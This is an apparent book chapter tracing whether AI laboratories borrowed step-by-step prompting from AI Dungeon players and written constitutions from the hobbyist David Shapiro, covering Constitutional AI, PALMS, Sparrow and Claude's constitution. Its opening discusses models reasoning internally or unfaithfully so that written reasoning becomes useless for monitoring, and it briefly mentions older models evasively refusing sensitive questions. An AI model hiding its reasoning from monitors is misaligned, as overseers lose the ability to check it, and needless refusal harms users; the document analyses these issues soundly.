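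Models sometimes write hardly any reasoning to read. At the same reasoning setting, the models in HarvestBench produced between 2 and 1,720 tokens of reasoning per call. Quanta Magazine describes a continuing scientific dispute about whether the text that models write before answering is reasoning at all. The builders' claims do not depend on the outcome, because the quality of an agent's reasoning does not determine whether it reveals or conceals the agent's intentions.

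A more recent development could remove some of the text altogether. According to *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, 2026), TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's new Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth". A model with this design can run its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a word, so it can do more of its work without writing it down. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was "extremely concerned" by the reports about Astra and warned that, if OpenAI took the technique further, it could make a model's written reasoning useless for monitoring. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt worried that future models might reason almost entirely outside text.

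Astra appears to make limited use of the technique, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning was a core goal of the company's research. Although the reports do not show that Astra's reasoning is unreadable, they do show that readability depends on how developers choose to build a model. Shapiro had treated it as a permanent advantage of agents that use language.

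His strong claim is therefore false, because a model's text can leave out what produced its answer. A weaker version is still true. Written reasoning often reveals a lot, and a full log shows everything one call passes to the next. This would be true even of an agent built on Astra, as long as its program stored its memories and plans as text. But Astra could do more reasoning within each call without writing it down, so the log would reveal a smaller share of the agent's reasoning.

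GPT-3 suited Shapiro's purpose better than Astra does in one respect, because it could do only a fixed amount of internal calculation for each token, so any longer chain of thought had to pass through its text. But OpenAI had not trained it to use that text for reasoning, and its explanations may often have had little to do with its answers. The hint experiment would have been a good way to test this, but OpenAI has since withdrawn the models.

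## Did laboratories learn step-by-step prompting from players?

The hobbyists' best-documented discovery was a way to get GPT-3 to do arithmetic. The model usually failed at simple multiplication when users asked only for the answer. In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon noticed that it did much better if a character in the game worked through the problem step by step. Researchers at Google and elsewhere published similar techniques in 2021 and 2022, and laboratories now train models to reason this way. Some people say the laboratories copied the players.

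### Sums with a wolf spirit

The earliest examples in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* are screenshots from 4chan, an anonymous message board. In one, players talked to Holo, a wolf spirit from a series of Japanese novels. In another, they did arithmetic in a scene with Lilly, a character from the romance game *Katawa Shoujo*. On 17 July the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted similar experiments. KaryoKleptid also got GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another, like a loop in a computer program.

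The right answers were very unlikely to be luck, but it is less obvious why the model needed a character to produce them. Gwern argues in *NN Inner Monologue* that people seldom write out their working, so a model trained to imitate their writing gives an answer immediately. But in a scene where someone patiently explains a sum to a friend, a reader would expect the working next. Shapiro's first-person constitution relied on the same principle.

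### Why writing the steps helps

GPT-3 does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to give 17 × 24 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication before it writes the first digit. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can use those results from the text and only has to add them to get 408.

Gwern also gives a simple model of the benefit. Suppose a problem has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the answer. The probability of a correct answer is pⁿ, so for five steps:

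0.90⁵ ≈ 59%

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% therefore makes a correct final answer much more likely. Gwern suggests that breaking a problem into easier steps can do this, and that a model answering directly might have to be more than ten times larger to improve as much. The formula also helps explain why small models benefit less. At 70% per step, a model would solve only 17% of five-step problems, even if it wrote out every step carefully. The calculation is rough, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model sometimes notices a mistake and recovers.

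Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) later tested some other explanations in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. To check whether the extra calculation alone was enough, they had models write a row of dots instead of the working. The models did about as well as with no working at all, and the same happened when the explanation came after the answer. The steps therefore have to contain something useful and come before the answer. Shapiro's early prompts put the verdict before the explanation, the order that had brought no benefit in these tests.

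Wei and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 50 wrong answers from one model. In 46% of cases, the reasoning was correct apart from a minor slip, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. This fits Gwern's description of one error spoiling an otherwise sound solution.

Step-by-step prompting helps most with problems that have several steps and a definite answer. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. An instruction-tuned GPT-3's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a set of common-sense questions. Wei and colleagues did find gains on some common-sense tests with a larger Google model. Deciding what to tell Clare about her lab results is unlike arithmetic, so the players' success with sums is weak evidence that an inner monologue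 would improve an agent's moral judgement.

### Robertson's two copies of GPT-3

In a 2020 LessWrong post, Zachary Robertson took the idea further by dividing a task between copies of the model. The task was to add up a list recursively, by repeating one simple operation on a list that gets shorter each time. Given 4, 7 and 2, for example, the procedure removes the 4 and adds it to a running total, does the same with the 7 and the 2, and stops at 13 when the list is empty.

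Robertson began by asking GPT-3 how to do this. It failed to explain the first step properly but recovered after another prompt. Robertson then used two copies in separate tabs, one to return the first number on the list and the other to keep the running total. The model managed small additions but struggled with larger ones, and Robertson had to reroll twice during a full run because the model had not given an answer. Robertson also had to move text between the tabs and decide when each copy should run, which an ordinary program would do in a finished agent.

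One reader pasted the opening question into AI Dungeon and got a muddled plan that ended by recommending a function called recursive_sum(). Robertson replied that the reader had probably given up too early and should keep talking to it. Continuing also made sense because, according to Walton, the first output after a custom prompt came from GPT-2, so the reader may not have been talking to GPT-3 yet.

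Robertson described the idea as unoriginal. It appears to have come from iterated amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2018, since the post's two main parts are called "Factoring" and "Amplification". In that method, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, having copies of an AI system answer those, and combining the results. The researchers then train the system to imitate the whole team, a stage often called distillation. Robertson tried something like the first stage with GPT-3, without the training. One commenter recognised the connection and asked whether GPT-3 could also do a distillation step by writing code for the procedure it had just carried out.

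Robertson, a hobbyist, had probably got this idea from a laboratory, and then passed it on to others. Robertson's slide presentation from the same year, *GPT3*, defined chaining as breaking questions up and set aside time for a live session in AI Dungeon.

### From players to published papers

The clearest evidence that researchers learned from players is Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021). They describe Robertson's and KaryoKleptid's experiments, naming both, and present their own work as building on such methods. They also explain that users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's API had mostly shared prompting techniques on blogs and social media, in too many places to list completely.

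The players had guided GPT-3 through each problem themselves. Reynolds and McDonell wanted a prompt that would work on many problems without a person's help, and one they suggested was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They also recommended having the model reason before giving its answer, because a model that answers first may use the rest of its text to rationalise that answer.

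They did not measure how often these prompts led to correct answers. In one of their examples, the user defines f(x) as x times x and asks for f(f(3)). GPT-3 correctly states that f(3) is 9 but gives the final answer as 27 instead of 81. The sentence made the model show its working, which was the immediate aim, but the example is not evidence that it improved the model's arithmetic.

Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, published a related method in 2021. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* explains that prompts normally contain examples of an input and an output. Latitude added a line headed "reason" between the two, and GPT-3 then wrote its own reason before each new output. This is very close to the method Wei and colleagues tested in January 2022, whose examples contained an input, a chain of thought and an output.

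Meanwhile, researchers at Google were working on the same problem. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad. They mostly trained models to do this, but in some experiments they only put a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Date | Work | What got the model to write steps | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
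| July 2020 | AI Dungeon players | A conversation with a character | Screenshots and posts |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | A general sentence | A few sample outputs |
| Late 2021 | Nye and colleagues | Training, or a few worked examples | Polynomials, examples only: 8.8% correct without steps, 20.1% with them |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | Usually eight worked examples | School maths problems, Google's PaLM: 17.9% without steps, 56.9% with them |
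| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | A general sentence | School maths problems, GPT-3: 10.4% without steps, 40.7% with them |

The later papers contributed most in the last column. A screenshot could convince someone that GPT-3 had solved one problem, but showing how much the steps helped on average required a test set, which could also reveal when they did not help. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 real programming tasks, it correctly predicted the programs' results 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

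### Whom the papers credit

Nye and colleagues had a reason to try scratchpads that was unrelated to AI Dungeon. Some of them had helped find, in earlier research, that language models could write short programs but were bad at predicting what the programs would do. They thought one cause was that the model had to answer after a fixed amount of calculation. Other researchers had tried designing networks that could calculate for longer on harder problems. Nye and colleagues kept the existing network and changed the task so that the model could write as many steps as it needed.

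Wei and colleagues credit Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 had trained a model from scratch to solve maths problems with explanations in ordinary language. They also credit a 2021 OpenAI project that fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, and the scratchpad paper. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both the scratchpad paper and theirs, and four of the six people they thank for discussions also co-wrote the scratchpad paper. These credits and close ties are much better evidence of where they got their ideas than a resemblance to a post on 4chan.

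The reference list in the January 2023 version of their paper does not include Robertson, KaryoKleptid, Gwern or Shapiro. The main text does cite Reynolds and McDonell, for the point that results vary with the examples in a prompt. The researchers therefore knew by then of a paper that described the players' experiments. The citation does not show that they knew of it when they had the idea, or that they took the idea from it.

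Kojima and colleagues are more likely to have been influenced. They cite Reynolds and McDonell on designing prompts by hand, and their general sentence is much closer to "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" than to the worked examples of Wei and colleagues. Like Reynolds and McDonell, they also use further text to extract the final answer. Reynolds and McDonell suggested "Thus, the correct answer is", and one version that Kojima and colleagues used begins "Therefore, the answer". Kojima and colleagues present their method mainly as a simpler alternative to Wei's, so they may have arrived at the wording independently. But there is a documented route from the players to Reynolds and McDonell, and from them to a paper with a co-author at Google.

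### Did the laboratories copy the players?

Alex Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, makes the strongest claim for the players. He summarises his April 2026 article, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI ‘Reasoning’*, as showing that the AI industry is "just copying a trick" from those gamers. Gwern makes a more limited claim, that EleutherAI and several academic groups later "rediscovered" the technique. Taken literally, "rediscovered" would mean that they found it independently, although Gwern's quotation marks suggest some doubt.

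The players seem to have been the first to get a general-purpose language model to solve problems step by step through conversation alone, about 18 months before Wei's paper. But Ling and colleagues had a neural network explain its working in words three years before the players did, and the players did not develop the exact methods that researchers later named. Surveys usually credit the papers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) traces chain-of-thought prompting to published research, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes scratchpads to Nye and colleagues. Those credits are fair for the named methods, but they make the general technique look newer than it was.

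Laboratories could have missed players' earlier discovery of step-by-step prompting, but it was public. Players posted their results in July 2020, Gwern drew attention to them on a widely read page about GPT-3, and Reynolds and McDonell described them in a paper seven months later. These dates do not support one person's claim on LessWrong that only a small circle around AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years, and that it spread slowly because people kept it quiet. Anyone interested in prompting could have found it, although they would have had to look on message boards and social media.

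Another participant doubted that AI Dungeon was the source of the laboratories' work. They thought that anyone would try asking for steps with a model that is bad at maths, that people in the laboratories had often discussed it, and that it became popular when models became capable enough to benefit. Wei's results support the last point, because the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. The research behind the scratchpad paper also suggests that Google did not need the players' help.

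But model size does not explain the whole delay, because GPT-3 was already large enough in July 2020, when players were getting results from it. Laboratories still put most of their published effort into training models on worked solutions, which is more expensive than changing a prompt. If the cheaper method was obvious, it is a little surprising that they did not publish a thorough test of it until 2022. They may have tried it privately much earlier, but only records or recollections from inside the laboratories could show whether they did.

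On the published evidence, Nye and Wei's teams probably developed their methods mainly from earlier research, with some indirect influence from the players through Reynolds and McDonell. "Copying" is therefore too strong a word for how the laboratories came to use written reasoning. It also doesn't describe their later work, which used written reasoning to train models rather than to get more out of finished ones, as the players had. By 2023, according to Gwern, developers routinely trained models on reasoning that other models had written, and this had led to large gains in ability.

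## Did laboratories learn written constitutions and self-critique from hobbyists?

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022, 16 months after Shapiro's book came out. Both relied on a plain-language text called a "constitution", and Shapiro had announced his book on OpenAI's developer forum, so someone might understandably suspect borrowing.

The book came first, so laboratories could have learned from it, but the dates don't show that their researchers read it. The post in *Coming Soon* that directed readers to the finished book got four likes. The forum also belonged to a company other than Anthropic. Several Anthropic researchers had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, but by the end of 2021 they were publishing from Anthropic. Better evidence would come from how the method works, where its parts came from, and whom its inventors credit.

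### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. They wanted to make it harmless without having people label harmful answers. For this part of the training, people supplied only short written principles and a few worked examples, which together formed the constitution.

The first stage uses prompts designed to provoke bad answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated another 140,335. In one example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The program then instructs the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model responds that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. The program then instructs it to rewrite the answer, and the new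 version advises against hacking. The program repeats the critique and rewrite until it has done them four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.

So far this is prompt chaining, much like the plumber's agent that revised its message about number 12. But the researchers then fine-tune a model on the original question and the revised answer, leaving out everything in between. After many thousands of these pairs, the model tends to advise against hacking on its first attempt. They also train it on ordinary helpful answers so that it remains useful.

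In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model receives both as a multiple-choice question, with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The program doesn't just record the choice. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to A and B and converts them into a label:

preference for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

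For example, if the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75. A close judgement therefore has less influence than a clear one. The researchers then use reinforcement learning much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, except that these labels replace people's judgements of harmlessness. People still supply the labels for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harmlessness. The new models were almost never evasive, while the older ones had often responded to sensitive questions with "I can't answer that". But the comparison somewhat favours the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas the older models had probably been rewarded for dodging. Too much training also caused problems, including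 harsh replies and stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Bai and colleagues reported a result that bears directly on the builders' hopes for self-critique. They compared revisions written after a critique with revisions written without one. Critiques helped small models but made little difference to large ones, and many were inaccurate or overstated. In an example about shoplifting, the fourth critique was that the answer might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned a child. Despite these flaws, the revised answers were usually less harmful.

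They kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. But if a large model revises about as well without a critique, the critique may not be what improved the answer. This is the faithfulness problem again, and the written reasoning looks especially convincing here because a better answer comes straight after it.

### What changes: the model or its prompt

| | NLCA | Constitutional AI |
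|---|---|---|
| When a model sees the constitution | While the agent is running | During training |
| What it judges | The situation, and sometimes a proposed action | Finished answers |
| What the judgement changes | The notes behind one reply | The model's parameters, often called weights |
| Form of the constitution | A first-person description of the agent | Instructions for criticising or comparing answers |
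| How to change the values | Edit the text | Edit the text and train again |

The third row shows the most important difference. If Shapiro had deleted Raven's constitution and its other moral prompts, the next reply would have come from an ordinary GPT-3 model that had not been trained on them. A model trained with Constitutional AI keeps what it learned from its principles even when they are absent from the prompt. Since the principles are not in the context window, a long conversation cannot push them out of it.

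The builders' approach has an advantage here too, because anyone could read the values Raven was working from in its prompt. With Constitutional AI, the principles show what the trainers were aiming for, but people have to test the model to find out what it learned. Changing the values also requires retraining, although one attraction of the method was that this would not require new human labels for harm.

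Shapiro's plans were closer to Constitutional AI than his working chatbot was. He intended to fine-tune agents on their own memories of applying the three goals, so both designs train a model on text it wrote under the influence of stated values. But he only got as far as fine-tuning a model on prepared examples, while Bai and colleagues built the whole process and compared the results with other training methods.

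### The laboratories' own route

The laboratories had been working towards this since at least 2018. Christiano's amplification proposal, which had probably inspired Robertson's experiment with two copies of GPT-3, appeared that year. So did debate, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer to help a person judge it. Both proposals address how people can supervise a system whose work is too difficult for them to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) use bugs in computer code to illustrate the underlying idea. Finding a bug is hard, but checking one that someone else has pointed out is easier, so an AI that points out bugs can make its supervisor more effective.

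Laboratories came to written values by another route. In June 2021, two months before Shapiro's book, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) described an experiment at OpenAI. Solaiman and Dennison wrote short positions on sensitive subjects, such as opposing violence and treating beauty as subjective. They then prepared 80 questions, which a professional writer answered in line with the positions and the researchers' other guidelines, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the questions and answers.

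Raters scored how well each answer fitted the positions, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. On health questions, the average for the largest GPT-3 rose from 3.20 to 4.56. To check whether training on any good prose would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison also tuned models on passages from books and Wikipedia, which helped much less. Their written positions guided the people who prepared the training data, and the model learned from the examples.

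Anthropic tried prompting next. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Like Shapiro, they reduced their aims to three short items and expected them to conflict, but unlike his, their list included honesty. They gave the model a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because it continued the assistant's character.

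That supports Shapiro's idea that a description of a good speaker can influence what a model writes. However, the prompt would have filled GPT-3's context window about three times over. Askell and colleagues had a larger window, but they also found a way to move the prompt's effect into the model. If C is the prompt and X is some later text, they trained the model so that

P(X) without the prompt ≈ P(X | C) with the original model

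Anthropic's researchers trained a model to behave roughly as if the prompt were still there, which freed the prompt's space for other text. They called this context distillation. It was a step from the builders' kind of value specification towards Constitutional AI, which appeared a year later. The researchers already expected prompting to have serious limits. For instance, they worried that a model would imitate an honest-seeming person without being honest about its own abilities.

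Two projects in 2022 were close precedents for the remaining parts. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries and then improve them. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was that the summary should mention the setting was a video game, and the revision added Minecraft. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Only large models could use critiques to improve their own summaries, and Saunders and colleagues warned that even these models might detect flaws that they did not put into words.

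Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 written rules (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). A person received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had. The researchers trained a second model to predict these judgements and used its predictions to train Sparrow. The finished chatbot broke the rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

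By late 2022, laboratories had published work on written values, on model-written critiques and revisions, and on training a prompt's effect into a model's weights. Bai and colleagues call some of the earlier self-critique work "very similar" to their first stage. Their main contribution was to combine these ideas and use a model for the judging that people had done for Sparrow.

### Whom the researchers credit

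The 26 references in *Constitutional AI*, by Bai and colleagues, include neither Shapiro's book nor any other work by an independent builder. Its acknowledgements don't name an independent builder either, and neither do those in the papers by Askell and colleagues and Saunders and colleagues. Its contribution statement credits Jared Kaplan with developing the main ideas, in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Kaplan had also led the 2021 project on prompting and helped write its 14 conversations.

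The credits in these papers fit well with the laboratories having reached these methods through their own earlier work. Amodei co-wrote the 2018 papers on amplification and debate as well as *Constitutional AI*. Christiano, who also co-wrote both 2018 papers, is thanked for discussions in the acknowledgments of the papers by Askell, Saunders and Bai. Irving, the lead author of the debate paper, was one of Sparrow's supervisors. The same few people had been discussing these problems for years.

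Researchers do not cite everything they read, and a self-published book is easier to leave out than a conference paper. Suppose someone initially put the chance that Shapiro had influenced Anthropic at 20%, and thought that researchers he had influenced would have credited him half the time. After finding no credit, the chance should fall to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

Both starting figures are guesses. The point is that a missing citation lowers the probability without getting it close to zero.

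Laboratories sometimes credited independent writers. In an OpenAI paper, Solaiman and Dennison credit Gwern with noticing that GPT-3 did arithmetic better when large numbers contained commas, and OpenAI's tests used commas after that. The finding had nothing to do with values, but the citation shows that people at OpenAI read at least one hobbyist's work.

*Constitutional AI* has one indirect link to the hobbyists, through its use of step-by-step reasoning. In some experiments, Bai and colleagues prompted a model with "Let's think step-by-step" before it compared answers, and they credit the phrase to Kojima and colleagues. Kojima's team cited Reynolds and McDonell, who described the AI Dungeon players' experiments. The link is weak, but every step has a citation, unlike the link through Shapiro's constitution.

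### Where the name came from

The most striking part of the coincidence is the shared word "constitution". Shapiro took it from governments. Bai and colleagues say they used it because their method relies on a short list of principles, and because they wanted to emphasise that anyone who builds a general AI system has to choose some principles to govern it, even if these stay hidden. In a policy memo, Anthropic likewise attributes the name to the set of principles the system can use to evaluate its outputs.

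Anthropic explained its choice of word again in 2026, writing that "there was no perfect existing term" and that "constitution" was the best one available (quoted in *Anthropic is Reading Asimov*). None of these explanations mentions Shapiro. They do suggest a shared source, the political constitution, which is probably the first thing an English speaker would think of when naming a short text of governing principles.

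Isaac Asimov is another possible common source. His robot stories, which began in the 1940s, popularized the idea of giving machines a few plainly worded laws, and many of the plots depend on those laws going wrong. Shapiro grew up with *Star Trek* and admired its android, Data, whose "positronic" brain comes from Asimov. Bai and colleagues do not cite Asimov, but AI researchers generally know his work.

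Some of the laboratories' and hobbyists' rules are very similar, though there is no sign that either group copied them from the other. Sparrow could not offer financial advice but could answer general questions about investment, which closely matches one of Raven's rules. OpenAI's PALMS positions ruled out diagnosing patients, as Shapiro's constitution for the doctor's office did two months later. These similarities most likely come from the law. Solaiman and Dennison cite California's rules on practising medicine without a licence, and Glaese and colleagues consulted a legal expert at DeepMind about their rules on professional advice.

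The case for direct influence would be stronger if Anthropic had reproduced something peculiar to Shapiro. His most distinctive choices were the three goals, the first-person voice and the agent's sense of its own identity. The critique request in Anthropic's wifi example instead covers racism, sexism, toxicity and crime. The similarities between the two projects are more general, and both used models that follow written instructions.

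On this evidence, Anthropic probably developed Constitutional AI independently of hobbyists, drawing on its own earlier work and that of other laboratories. Shapiro deserves credit for describing a language-model agent with a written constitution more than a year earlier. Someone at Anthropic may have seen his book, and a recollection or an old message could still show that it influenced Constitutional AI.

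### What became of the builders' designs

Shapiro's ideas are easier to trace in his own later work. In October 2023 he and several colleagues published *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*, which describes an agent made of layers. The top layer, called the Aspirational Layer, contains a constitution and serves as the agent's "moral compass". It keeps the three goals from 2021 and adds a second set of values, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

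Adding the declaration makes it much harder to argue that a world of machines without people would satisfy the constitution. The framework presents the declaration as a human-centred balance to goals that cover all living and sentient beings. It also relies on the model to work out particular duties from these texts, as Shapiro had done with the word "suffering". It is still difficult to decide what to do when a right and a goal conflict.

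Human rights had already served as a source for such documents in 2021, when PALMS used United Nations guidelines to choose its topics on injustice. The 2023 framework also allows any moral framework that appears in the model's training data to serve as the second set of values. This is convenient for builders, but it makes the constitution's content depend even more on who writes it.

NLCA is harder to connect with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the agent scripts of 2023. Like NLCA, they call a model repeatedly and store text for later, but there is no documented link from Shapiro's book to either project. Anyone who wanted GPT-4 to carry out a long task had to give it memory and a way to choose the next step, so similar designs are not surprising.

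Herd's account of that period also makes independent invention more plausible. He wrote in 2023 that he, and probably many others, had avoided publicly discussing how to turn language models into agents because the information might be dangerous. If he was right, several people had the general idea and Shapiro was unusual in publishing it. The new scripts also made a standing statement of values, the part Shapiro cared about most, optional.

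### Laboratories' value documents in 2026

Leading laboratories now routinely use value documents when building models. After releasing its assistant, Claude, Anthropic published the principles it had used in training. *Claude's Constitution* argued that explicit values are easier to understand and adjust than values a model picks up from large amounts of human feedback. Shapiro had made much the same argument for writing an agent's values in English.

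The current version, from January 2026, is far more ambitious. It has more than 20,000 words on Claude's values, character and ethics (Rozenshtein, 2026), about 13 times as much text as GPT-3 could process at once. So far, this supports Shapiro's prediction that constitutions would grow much longer.

Shapiro's other prediction, that agents would consult a huge number of specific rules, has held up less well. Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic's preference for models that "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules," which is closer to Shapiro's three goals than to his censorship clauses. Anthropic's stated reason is that a model has to use good judgement in situations its trainers did not foresee. Shapiro left "suffering" undefined for the same reason.

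Anthropic still uses the document mainly in training. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Askell, who worked on the 2021 prompt and on Constitutional AI, now leads the company's work on Claude's personality. Anthropic's method therefore now includes a description of a character, as Shapiro's prompts did, although Anthropic tries to build that character into the model's weights.

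Other features of Anthropic's document have no close equivalent in Raven's constitution. It sets an order of authority, with the company first, then businesses that build products with Claude, then users. Shapiro, who was developer, operator and user at once, did not need one. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic's document refers to Claude in the third person and occasionally the second. Raven's constitution was written in the first person. Shapiro also assumed that a machine feels no pain, but Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as uncertain and includes a section on its wellbeing.

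OpenAI's value document, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* mentions it alongside Anthropic's document and welcomes this kind of openness, but warns that grand ethical language can mislead people about how a company governs its models. A document may help train a model but still place few limits on the company that wrote it.

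In a February 2026 dispute, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits were in a contract. Anthropic's constitution, which the company acknowledged does not govern military deployments, played no part. Shapiro worried in 2021 about governments writing their own goals for an agent, but he said less about customers powerful enough to negotiate which rules applied.
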